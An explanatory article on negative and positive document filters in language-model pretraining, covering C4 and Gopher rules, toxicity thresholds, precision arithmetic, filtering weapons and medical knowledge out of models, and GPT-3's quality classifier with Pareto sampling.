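# Negative and positive document filters in language-model pretraining

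## How negative and positive document filters differ

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In pretraining, its developers train it on a very large, mostly unsorted body of writing. They later teach it to answer questions or follow instructions. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a modern pretraining corpus holds billions or trillions of them. The people who assemble a corpus mostly make decisions about whole documents, such as web pages, books and articles. A document filter is a procedure that keeps some documents and discards the rest before training starts.

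Most of the documents are web pages, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new batch of pages roughly every month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) puts that month's batch at 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes before compression. Much of this text is useless for teaching a model language, yet it takes as much computing time per token as useful prose. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists boilerplate, error messages and offensive text among the common contents of raw web data. It also reports that when the builders of the Pile, a well-known corpus, counted the most frequent 13-token sequences, repeated characters ranked highest, with a string of dashes appearing 11 million times.

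Developers discard most of the web text they collect. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese built from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, and gives document counts for most stages of the work. The pipeline reduced 5.39 billion raw entries to 24.6 million documents, fewer than one in two hundred. The share left after a filter is its retention rate, which depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. Over the last two steps of this pipeline, about 17 per cent of the documents survived but 23 per cent of the tokens, because the surviving documents were longer on average.

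### The document that fits no description

The two terms come from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). A negative filter removes a chosen category of text, on the assumption "that everything else is usable", while a positive filter keeps a chosen category and removes everything else. The paper's example of a negative filter is the word list behind C4, a widely used English corpus made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. C4's builders removed every page that contained a word on a list of obscenities. For positive filters, the paper cites GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, whose developers trained classifiers to pick out crawled pages similar to a reference set of trusted text, such as Wikipedia, books or the pages that Wikipedia articles cite.

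Negative and positive filters both remove some bad text and keep some good text. They differ in what they do with a document that matches neither the unwanted category nor the trusted one. A negative filter keeps such a document, while a positive filter drops it. Nearly all crawled documents are unlabelled, meaning nobody has judged them wanted or unwanted, so this default determines whether most of the corpus is kept.

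Vinagre and colleagues wanted European rather than Brazilian Portuguese, so one of their first steps was a negative filter that removed pages under Brazil's .br domain. They decided against a positive filter that would keep only pages under Portugal's .pt domain, because a large proportion of good European Portuguese is on other domains. The Arquivo.pt portion of the earlier corpus used to train GlórIA contained only .pt news sites. Both filters check only a page's address, so a Lisbon blog with a .com address would pass the negative filter and fail the positive one, regardless of its text.

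### A thousand documents

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 documents. One hundred resemble trusted text, and all of those are useful for training. Another 150 belong to a category the designer wants to remove, and all of those are useless. The remaining 750 match neither description; 600 are useful and 150 are useless. Suppose also that each filter recognises its own category without error.

The negative filter removes the 150 unwanted documents and keeps 850, of which 150 are useless. The positive filter keeps 100 documents, all useful, and removes 600 of the 700 useful documents in the crawl. Those 600 are false removals (removed documents that would have been useful or harmless), even though the filter correctly identified which documents resemble the reference set.

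Now reverse the split, so that 150 of the 750 are useful and 600 are not.

| Useful and useless among the 750 | Filter | Documents kept | Useful kept | Useless kept | Useful lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 150 | Negative | 850 | 700 | 150 | 0 |
| 600 and 150 | Positive | 100 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| 150 and 600 | Negative | 850 | 250 | 600 | 0 |
| 150 and 600 | Positive | 100 | 100 | 0 | 150 |

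The positive filter returns the same 100 documents from both crawls. The useless share of the negative filter's output rises from 18 to 71 per cent, even though the filter is unchanged.

Suppose that *u* of the 750 documents are useful, that keeping a useful document has benefit *b*, and that keeping a useless one does harm *c*. Compared with the positive filter, the negative filter keeps *u* more useful documents and 750 − *u* more useless ones, so it is the better choice when *ub* > (750 − *u*)*c*, or *u*/750 > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a useless document does as much harm as a useful one does good, the negative filter is better when more than half of the 750 are useful. If a useless document does nine times as much harm, the share must exceed 90 per cent, so the positive filter is better for the first crawl, where the share is 80 per cent. Adding up the effects of individual documents is a simplification,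 but the case for dropping unlabelled text does get stronger as the possible contents get worse.

A model needs a certain amount of text, and 100 documents may not be enough, which is a reason to keep more of them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) note in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that if a filter keeps too small a fraction of documents, developers have to train on the same ones repeatedly and risk overfitting, where the model memorises its training text instead of learning from it.

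Nobody designing a real filter knows *u*. It may not even have one value, because usefulness depends on what the model is for, and a good forum post looks nothing like a good academic paper. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth, and that by "toxic" or "quality" they mean only that a document triggered a particular classifier.

### Rules and classifiers

Negative filters are often crude rules and positive filters are often trained models, but either kind can be a rule or a model.

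A rule can be negative, like the list of obscenities or the ban on .br addresses, or positive, like a list of approved websites, which filters documents without machine learning. Albalak and colleagues describe another positive rule, in which the developers of PaLM collected program code by keeping only files with an approved extension, such as ".py".

Classifiers can serve as either kind of filter. The quality classifiers used for GPT-3 and PaLM are positive filters, while a toxicity classifier is normally a negative one. For example, the builders of GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese corpus described in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), moved every document with a toxicity score above 3 into a separate subset for toxicity research and left the others in the main corpus. They also scored documents for educational quality, so a document can have both a score suited to a negative filter and one suited to a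 positive filter.

Both kinds of filter use a classifier to score each document and a threshold to decide which documents to keep. In a negative filter, a high score indicates an unwanted trait, such as toxicity, and documents above the threshold are removed. In a positive filter, a high score indicates a desired trait, such as resemblance to Wikipedia, and documents below the threshold are removed. A document that has neither trait scores low on both, so the negative filter keeps it and the positive filter removes it.

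### Why they are not mirror images

One objection to this distinction is that if every document is either good or bad, removing the bad and keeping the good are the same operation. Any filter can also be described either way. For example, a toxicity filter can be said to keep non-toxic text, and a Wikipedia filter to remove text unlike Wikipedia.

A negative filter can logically be relabelled as a positive one, or the reverse, but relabelling doesn't provide examples of the new category. Someone building a toxicity filter can collect insults and threats, along with comments that annotators found inoffensive, but inoffensive text isn't necessarily useful. A page of navigation links, for example, is inoffensive but has little value as training text. Someone building a quality filter has millions of Wikipedia articles but no matching collection of text that deserves removal, and usually uses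 the unfiltered crawl instead. Albalak and colleagues report that GPT-3's classifier learned to separate the reference set from unfiltered Common Crawl documents. Some of those documents were surely good, but the training procedure treated them all as negative examples. Statisticians call learning from one labelled class and an unlabelled mixture positive-unlabelled learning.

The same method is still standard. Nait Saada and colleagues describe it as training a classifier on equal numbers of documents from the trusted set and the crawl, scoring the crawled documents, and keeping the top-scoring fraction. They also find that the method helps more by removing poor text than by making the corpus resemble the trusted set, so much of a positive filter's benefit may come from what it discards.

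Some newer classifiers are trained on labelled examples of both good and bad text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) examines "educational" filters, for which a large language model rates a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 and a much smaller model learns to reproduce the ratings. The sample includes low-rated pages, so unlabelled crawl pages are no longer needed as examples of bad text. However, the labels are a model's judgements, and human annotators scored pages 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did in a set of 100 chosen because the classifier was especially sensitive to their style. The researchers also had a model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. Across three such classifiers, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the rewritten pages passed a threshold of 3 after originally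 scoring 2 or lower. These are still positive filters, because they remove pages that earn no points, and they partly reward resemblance to Wikipedia, which they were not meant to do.

One-sided examples also go out of date. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 web pages in July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on about 10 per cent of them, and on more than a third of those published since November 2022. A 2019 list of unwanted categories has no entry for such pages, so a negative filter built on it keeps any that break no other rule. Whether a positive filter from the same year keeps them depends on their style, and a machine-written page in fluent encyclopedic prose may well pass. Whether either outcome is a mistake depends on how useful the pages are, which neither filter measures.

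### Borderline steps

Three common steps in corpus building do not fall neatly on either side.

Language identification is usually one of the first filters applied. It is a positive filter, because it keeps a document only if a classifier is confident enough that the document is in a chosen language. Vinagre and colleagues used a probability threshold of 0.799 for European Portuguese. For English, according to Albalak and colleagues, C4 used a threshold of 0.99, while the later corpora RefinedWeb and Dolma used 0.65 and 0.5. Even the 0.5 threshold removed 61.7 per cent of web pages. A document that switches languages several times may fail because no single language scores highly enough. Spam in flawless English passes, so it makes sense to treat the step as a filter for language that gives almost no information about quality.

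Language identification also has a typical weakness of positive filters, a reference set narrower than what it represents. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) collected web text in 109 language varieties, labelled line by line by volunteers, mostly researchers working on their own languages. They compared eight language identifiers on this and other test sets and found none that did well across all kinds of text. For many less common languages, the identifiers' training data is largely religious, and much of the rest comes from clean sources such as Wikipedia and government documents. Even in English, identifiers do worse on social media and non-standard varieties, so pages written in those varieties can be removed before any quality filter runs.

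Minimum stop-word rules are harder to classify as positive or negative. Stop words are the very common words of a language, such as "the" and "of" in English, and Vinagre and colleagues removed any document with fewer than two from a fixed Portuguese list. Read literally, the rule is positive, because it keeps only documents that have a named feature. In practice, it mostly removes keyword lists and leftover text from page layouts, while almost any connected prose passes, whatever its subject or style. The rule is better classed as negative because it keeps even kinds of writing that its designer never imagined. Longpre and colleagues instead treat simple tests of length, stop words, punctuation and repetition as a separate approach. The classification also depends on what the corpus is meant to contain. If it is meant to include tables or program code, the same rule would drop much of the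 wanted material for lacking ordinary sentences.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, is neither a negative nor a positive filter. Either kind of filter can be applied to a single document in isolation, whereas deduplication depends on what else is in the collection and may remove a document identical to one it keeps. Albalak and colleagues class it separately from most other filtering because it is meant to make the corpus more varied, while the other steps move the corpus towards some target.

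Deduplication can nevertheless account for much of the reduction in a corpus's size. In the Portuguese corpus, surface rules and language identification together kept 44 per cent of the documents that reached them. Deduplication within each collection then kept 20 per cent of the remainder, largely because the archive revisits news sites every day. A single retention rate for the whole pipeline is therefore a poor measure of how strict its filters were. Vinagre and colleagues preserved some information about the removed copies by giving each surviving document a weight that grows with the number of near-copies found. The weight is capped to limit the influence of spam and boilerplate, and anyone training on the corpus can use it to repeat text that appeared repeatedly on the web.

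## Writing a negative filter: rules, word lists and harm classifiers

To build a negative filter, a designer defines the category to remove, chooses a detector for it, sets the threshold at which the detector removes a document, and estimates how much of the category still gets through. The definition determines what counts as an error in every later step. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of small language models. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. Under this definition, even a perfect detector would leave a page about postnatal depression in the corpus. They based the definition mostly on the exam questions they planned to use as a test.

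Designers can also decide to leave a category unfiltered. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae and colleagues (2021) report that they removed sexually explicit pages from the training corpus for Gopher, DeepMind's language model, but kept toxic text. They kept it because some applications need a model that can recognise abuse and because toxicity filters can introduce new biases against marginalised groups.

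### C4's rules for lines and pages

The detectors that need the least compute are heuristic rules, which test surface features of a document without a model. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built C4 with about half a dozen such rules, meant to keep only natural English prose.

Some of their rules edit a page line by line. They keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. They remove any line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch JavaScript on. Other rules discard the whole page if it has fewer than five sentences, contains the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, or includes any word from a public list of obscenities.

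Under these rules, a news article loses its menu and share buttons but keeps its paragraphs. A recipe may keep its method but loses its ingredients, because lines like "200 g flour" don't end with a full stop. A programming tutorial can be removed entirely because of a single code sample, since the rules discard pages with curly brackets, which are common in code and rare in prose. Removing code suited Raffel and colleagues, who tested their models on translation, summarisation and questions about English text, but anyone who wants a model that can program has to drop the curly-bracket rule.

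A rule's effect depends heavily on whether it acts on lines or on whole pages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) adopts C4's JavaScript rule but lists it as a test on documents. Applied that way, the rule would remove an entire page for containing a JavaScript warning, where C4 removes only the line.

A single match with the obscenity list removes a page, whether it is pornography, a court report or a leaflet on sexual health. The list has no threshold to adjust, so a designer can only edit it or require more matches. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released a version of C4 made without the list, so anyone can compare the two versions and see whose writing the list removed.

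### Gopher's thresholds

Rae and colleagues used more numerical rules for MassiveWeb, the web portion of Gopher's training text. Each rule measures a proportion and removes documents beyond a limit. The table gives the main settings, and its length limits are those restated in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*.

| Feature | Gopher's rules remove a document if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has under 50 or over 100,000 words |
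| Mean word length | it is under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Hash signs or ellipses | there is more than one for every ten words |
| Bullet points | they start more than 90% of lines |
| Ellipses at line ends | they end more than 30% of lines |
| Words containing a letter | they make up less than 80% of words |
| Stop words | it has fewer than two from a list of eight |
| Repeated lines | they make up over 30% of lines or 20% of characters |
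| Most frequent two-word sequence | it fills over 20% of characters |
| Repeated ten-word sequences | they fill over 10% of characters |

The rules measure repetition in several ways because it takes several forms. A shop page of 100 lines where "Add to basket" appears 40 times exceeds the 30 per cent limit on repeated lines, even though those lines hold few characters. A ten-line page that prints one long legal notice twice has few repeated lines, but it fails the limit on repeated characters if each copy fills a quarter of the page. The limits also tighten as the repeated sequence gets longer, from 20 per cent for two words to 10 per cent for ten, which makes sense because ordinary prose often repeats a pair of words but seldom ten in a row.

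Rae and colleagues considered using a language model to rank documents by probability, but decided against it. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model can give it a high probability, and scoring a whole crawl this way takes a lot of compute. When they trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on small samples of the corpus, the models trained on text filtered with the simple rules were clearly better at predicting held-out text than those trained on unfiltered pages.

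Most of the documents such rules remove are very short, so document counts can be a poor guide to how much text each rule removes. *FLUX* (2026) reports that Gopher's quality rules removed 12.6 million documents from 10,000 archive files in a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. About 71 per cent of those documents had too few words, but they held only 8 per cent of the tokens removed. The rule about words containing letters removed a quarter as many documents as the word-count rule, but almost five times as many tokens.

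How much each rule removes also depends on the order of the rules, since a rule can only remove what the earlier ones left. In the pipeline of *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the 50-word minimum removed 0.6 per cent of the input, while a rule about line breaks removed 23 per cent.

Gopher's stop words are "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with", so the rule needs a new list for every other language. Translating the English list doesn't work well, because "the" alone can be "der", "die" or "das" in German. *FineWeb2* (2025) instead counted words in reference texts for each language and took every word above a set frequency, keeping Gopher's minimum of two per document. The resulting lists still had to be cleaned, because the Wikipedia editions of some languages contained so much English that English words got onto the lists.

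### Blocked web addresses

A list of blocked addresses rejects a page because of the site it comes from. Rae and colleagues relied on SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit pages. The *FLUX* pipeline combines a public list of blocked domains with a search for suspicious fragments inside the address. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an English corpus of 2 trillion tokens built at the Chinese company Meituan. They merged public lists with their own rules to remove spam and adult sites, and kept 39.1 billion of 41.4 billion documents (94.5 per cent).

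Filtering with a site blocklist takes little compute because it doesn't require analysing the text. For the same reason, it misses spam sites too new to be listed and removes good pages on blocked sites.

### Rules that mistake science for rubbish

All the rules so far use unusual form as a sign of worthless content, but scientific and technical pages often have an unusual form too. A page of equations has few words containing letters, a software manual may consist almost entirely of bullet points, and a definition can be complete in 30 words.

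Li and colleagues tested the conventional rules one at a time on sampled pages, using a model's annotations and manual checks to see how many removals were correct. They then dropped five rules, which concerned median word length, stop words, very long documents, bullet points and ellipses. They loosened three others:

| Rule | Usual setting | CuraWeb's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Remove if the word count is at or below | 50 | 25 |
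| Remove if the ratio of symbols to words is above | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Remove if the alphabetic ratio is below | 0.8 | 0.26 |

They also exempted documents from the rules if a classifier had labelled them as mathematics, science and engineering, or code, and sent these documents straight to a later model-based filter.

The revised rules kept 34.2 billion of the 39.1 billion documents, or 87.3 per cent. The original rules would have kept 12.7 billion, or 32.6 per cent. On a sampled test set, 90 per cent of the new removals were correct, and between 90 and 95 per cent of high-quality documents were kept. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that roughly half a billion of the 4.9 billion removals were wrong.

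The old rules very likely discard a large amount of useful text. Li and colleagues regard the gap between 87.3 and 32.6 per cent as clear proof of this, but the gap alone can't prove it, because looser rules also let in more rubbish. The next stage provides better evidence. Their quality model kept 23.2 billion of the 34.2 billion documents, and the old rules would have passed at most 12.7 billion of those, removing at least 10.5 billion that the quality model kept. This argument depends on the accuracy of the quality model, which was trained on labels produced by GPT-4o.

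Much of the damage came from using the same setting for every subject. A designer who can't run a subject classifier on the whole crawl can at least test each rule on a few hundred pages of mathematics, code and reference material before applying it to everything.

### Toxicity scores and where to cut them

Rules work poorly when the unwanted category depends on meaning. For toxicity, designers instead use classifiers, which usually output scores from 0 to 1.

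The customary thresholds are less well justified than one might expect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of toxicity in online comments, runs two versions of the open-source classifier Detoxify at a threshold of 0.6 and another classifier at 0.5. The 0.6 comes from earlier research that used it for Perspective, a different classifier. Because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in two models, the study also sets each classifier's threshold to flag the known proportion of toxic comments. If trusted labels mark 3 per cent of comments as toxic, the classifier flags the 3 per cent with the highest scores. This method flags the right number of comments but not necessarily the right ones, and it requires a labelled sample from the same population.

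Most of these classifiers learned from short comments, which makes them harder to apply to web pages. The study cuts every text off at 256 tokens, which is reasonable for comments but would ignore most of a long article. Rae and colleagues found that Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of passages of up to 100 tokens, and to 0.6 per cent of whole documents. They also found higher scores for program code than for Wikipedia, and suggested that the classifier was unsure about text so unlike its training data.

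A filter can use two thresholds and give the documents between them a second check. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for the smaller datasets used after pretraining, accepts a text whose highest Detoxify score is below 0.1, rejects one above 0.5, and can send anything in between to a large language model for review. For medical, legal or social-science text, it recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2, because serious writing about abuse or disease would otherwise go to the expensive language model too often. The same method suits a pretraining corpus if few enough documents fall between the thresholds.

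### How rare categories produce wrong removals

Suppose a crawl has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1 per cent are harmful. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The filter therefore removes 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful documents, leaving 500, and also removes 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Only 32 per cent of the 29,300 removals are correct.

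The share of removals that are correct is the filter's precision, and the share of harmful documents it catches is its recall. If *p* is the share of harmful documents, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of false flags on harmless text, precision is *pr*/(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The same classifier gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Harmful share | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Harmful documents left |
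|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 50 |

This is why test scores can mislead. Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the classifier in this example has a precision of 98 per cent and an F1 of 0.96. On the crawl with 1 per cent harmful text, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.48.

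Two wrong removals for every right one may still be acceptable, since the filter removes only 2 per cent of the harmless text. The loss matters more if the mistakes cluster in one subject. If they all fell in a subject that made up 5 per cent of the crawl, it would lose about 40 per cent of its pages. Mistakes do tend to cluster, because the harmless pages that most resemble dangerous biology are also about biology.

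The documents a filter keeps are harder to study than the ones it removes. In the example, 500 of the 970,700 documents kept are harmful, or about one in 1,900. Someone who reads 1,000 of them at random has a 60 per cent chance of finding no harmful documents, and would have to read about 5,800 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reading documents that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, because misses are likely to be common there. Another method is to add known harmful documents and count how many the filter catches, though the result applies only to harmful documents of the same kind.

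### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Since 2025 several groups have used negative filters to stop models from learning about weapons. These filters target a body of knowledge, and they succeed if the trained model lacks it.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers for filtering out harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones for the comparison. The classifiers ranged from a simple model based on pairs of words to a large model given a written definition of harm. The large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored best, with an F1 of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which reached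 0.94.

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. They tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge used as a proxy for weapons expertise. Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on prose, code, general knowledge and natural science did not drop significantly. They don't report what share of documents they removed, so readers can't tell how selective the filter was.

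Chen and colleagues' most useful result for a filter designer was a failed attempt to add the large model as a second check on what the small one flagged. Although the large model had the best test score, the language model trained on the resulting data answered dangerous questions slightly more accurately than the unfiltered model. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in their test. They had also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched the intended category, which is good evidence of precision but doesn't show how many documents the filter missed.

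O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account in *Deep Ignorance*. Working at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, they filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter starts with a word list. They had a language model extract technical terms from research papers on the unwanted topics, then kept a term only if those papers supplied at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. More than 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus with no further check. Depending on the version, the filter either removes the rest immediately or passes them to a classifier. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

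The word list caught 98 per cent of the target documents in a test set, with a precision of 44 to 58 per cent. The test set had far more target documents than a crawl has, but also many deliberately difficult negatives, so precision on it is a poor guide to precision on the web. Removal rates are more informative. Used alone, the word list removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents. The rate fell to 0.94 per cent when O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier and removed only those that it scored above 0.5, meaning more likely than not to belong to the category. These were about one in nine of the documents the word list flagged.

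They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 instead of 0.5 for their main filter. In the last stage of training, which used a smaller and more scientific mixture of text, the filter removed 9.36 per cent of documents with the word list alone, 4.96 per cent with the classifier at 0.0105, and 2.02 per cent with the classifier at 0.5.

Measuring the outcome took some care. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer gives 46 per cent, which is better than the unfiltered model of Chen and colleagues managed on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question. They also made a completion version, in which the model never sees the options together and the test compares how probable it finds each answer. Chance is 25 per cent in both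 columns of results on biological threats:

| Filter in main training | Filter in last stage | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
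| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter brought the completion score to about chance. Multiple-choice scores stayed well above it, perhaps because models can still eliminate implausible options. The four filters differ little, and the one that removed the most did not consistently perform best. On this evidence, using a classifier to keep harmless documents that would otherwise be removed reduces safety only slightly. Some filtered models have higher general scores, but the gains come mostly from one test of reading long passages, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

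Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of papers about biological threats, and the filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models that had safeguards added after training. But the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one when they were simply given a passage that contained the answer.

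### Why a few missed documents matter more

A negative filter treats every document it doesn't remove as usable, which does little harm when the target is spam. If 500 of 10,000 spam pages get past the filter, they waste about a twentieth of the computing that all 10,000 would have, and they are too few to notice among a million documents.

Filtering out most of the documents on a subject removes a smaller share of what a model learns about it, because a model needs to see a fact only a limited number of times to learn it, and the first few documents teach more than the last few. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's knowledge of a subject grows with the logarithm of the number of documents about it. Cutting 10,000 documents to 500 then removes 95 per cent of the text but only about a third of the knowledge. The problem grows with the size of the corpus. The main training corpus in *Deep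 Ignorance* has 410 million documents. At the rates in the earlier example, a filter would leave 205,000 harmful documents in a corpus of that size, over eight times the number of papers in the collection from which O'Brien and colleagues built their word list.

Experiments on medicine support the concern. *DETER* (2026) tests a way of suppressing a subject during pretraining and compares it with ordinary filtering. The filter threshold with the best F1 would have left 15 per cent of medical documents in the corpus. The paper cites earlier work in which a model's predictions on the unwanted subject improved quickly once even a few such documents passed the filter. It therefore removes the highest-scoring documents, amounting to 20 per cent of all tokens, instead of using that threshold.

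A model can also learn an unwanted subject from documents that are mainly about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English pages, picked up some French from the phrases quoted in them. In their own corpus of educational web pages, only 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens, and their document classifier flagged 18 per cent as medical. At least 59 per cent therefore contained some medicine but would pass the filter, such as a farming article that mentions food poisoning. Only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, and the filter removed the other half with them.

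Rathi and Radford's answer was to filter individual tokens and keep the rest of each document. They trained a small classifier to label each token by its context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaces each of these tokens in the input.

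They compared the methods on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by measuring how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. After document filtering, the largest model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. After the stricter kind of token filtering, it did no better than one trained with one seven-thousandth. The document classifier had a higher F1 on its own task than the token classifier had on its task (0.94 against 0.89), so the advantage of token filtering came from filtering smaller units of text.

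The gap was narrower on exam questions. Both methods lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance, and neither noticeably hurt scores in unrelated subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered them in biology. In free-form answers, token filtering made correct medical statements at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering also left the models easier to control. After further training to refuse medical questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

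These results don't fully agree with *Deep Ignorance*, where document filtering did very well. The difference is clearest in how well filtering withstands retraining. O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering more than ten times as durable as safeguards added later. Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical ability took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model, and 13 times as many after the stricter token filtering. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Medicine is scattered across ordinary web pages in a way that specialised virology isn't, so removing whole documents should work better for virology.

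The effect of filtering on much larger models is also unclear. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Today's leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

Designers can compensate for a mediocre classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that small increases in labelling errors weakened a filter sharply, but that removing far more text than the threshold with the best F1 would remove restored much of the effect, provided the model was large enough to learn everything else from what remained. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text were also worse at predicting text unrelated to medicine. Filtering was about ten times less effective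 when it began 40 per cent of the way through training.

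## Training a positive filter: reference texts, scoring and sampling

Training a positive filter usually takes five steps: choose a reference set, choose a contrast set of ordinary text, train a scorer to distinguish the two, score every document in the crawl, and select documents by their scores. The first two steps need the most care because the scorer learns whatever separates the two sets, whether or not it relates to quality.

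### GPT-3's classifier

The best-known example is OpenAI's filter for GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, built the reference set from Wikipedia, a collection of books found on the web, and WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2. WebText holds pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma" (roughly, net upvotes), according to Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Reddit users therefore helped to decide, through their votes, what counted as good text. The contrast set was unfiltered Common Crawl.

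The scorer represents each document as a list of counts. A hash function assigns each word to one of a fixed number of slots, and the list records how many of the document's words fall in each slot. Hashing removes the need to store a vocabulary, but unrelated words sometimes share a slot. The list doesn't record word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same list.

Logistic regression then turns the counts into a score between 0 and 1. Training gives each slot *j* a weight *w*ⱼ, which is positive if the slot's words are more typical of the reference set and negative if they are more typical of the crawl. For a document with counts *x*ⱼ, the score is

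*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

and *b* is a constant. A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a *z* of 2.2 gives 0.9. Unless the designer adjusts the counts for length, long documents tend to get more extreme scores, because each extra word adds to *z* or subtracts from it. Nothing in the formula measures accuracy or clarity. A false article in the vocabulary of Wikipedia scores as well as a true one.

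### Keeping documents by chance

Instead of a hard cutoff at a fixed threshold, Brown and colleagues used chance. For each document they drew a random number with a function from NumPy, a Python library, and kept the document if

pareto(*α*) > 1 − *s*

NumPy's function returns numbers from 0 upwards, and the probability that a draw exceeds *t* is (1 + *t*)^(−*α*). Putting *t* = 1 − *s* gives the chance of keeping a document with score *s*:

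P(keep) = (2 − *s*)^(−*α*)

The filter may behave differently if it is rebuilt in software that uses a different Pareto distribution. In the textbook version with a minimum of 1, every draw is at least 1, so the rule would keep the whole crawl.

The parameter *α* controls how strict the rule is. Brown and colleagues set it to 9, and the table also includes a less strict setting for comparison.

| Score | Chance of being kept, *α* = 9 | Chance of being kept, *α* = 3 |
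|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The sampling method in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" keeps some low-scoring documents so that the corpus includes text unlike anything in the reference set. A good page of a kind missing from Wikipedia, books and WebText will score badly, and a hard cutoff would remove every page of that kind. The method's Pareto parameter, α, was set to 9 so that the distribution of scores among the kept documents would match WebText's. Trusted pages get middling scores too, so a corpus made only of top scorers would score higher overall than the trusted text itself.

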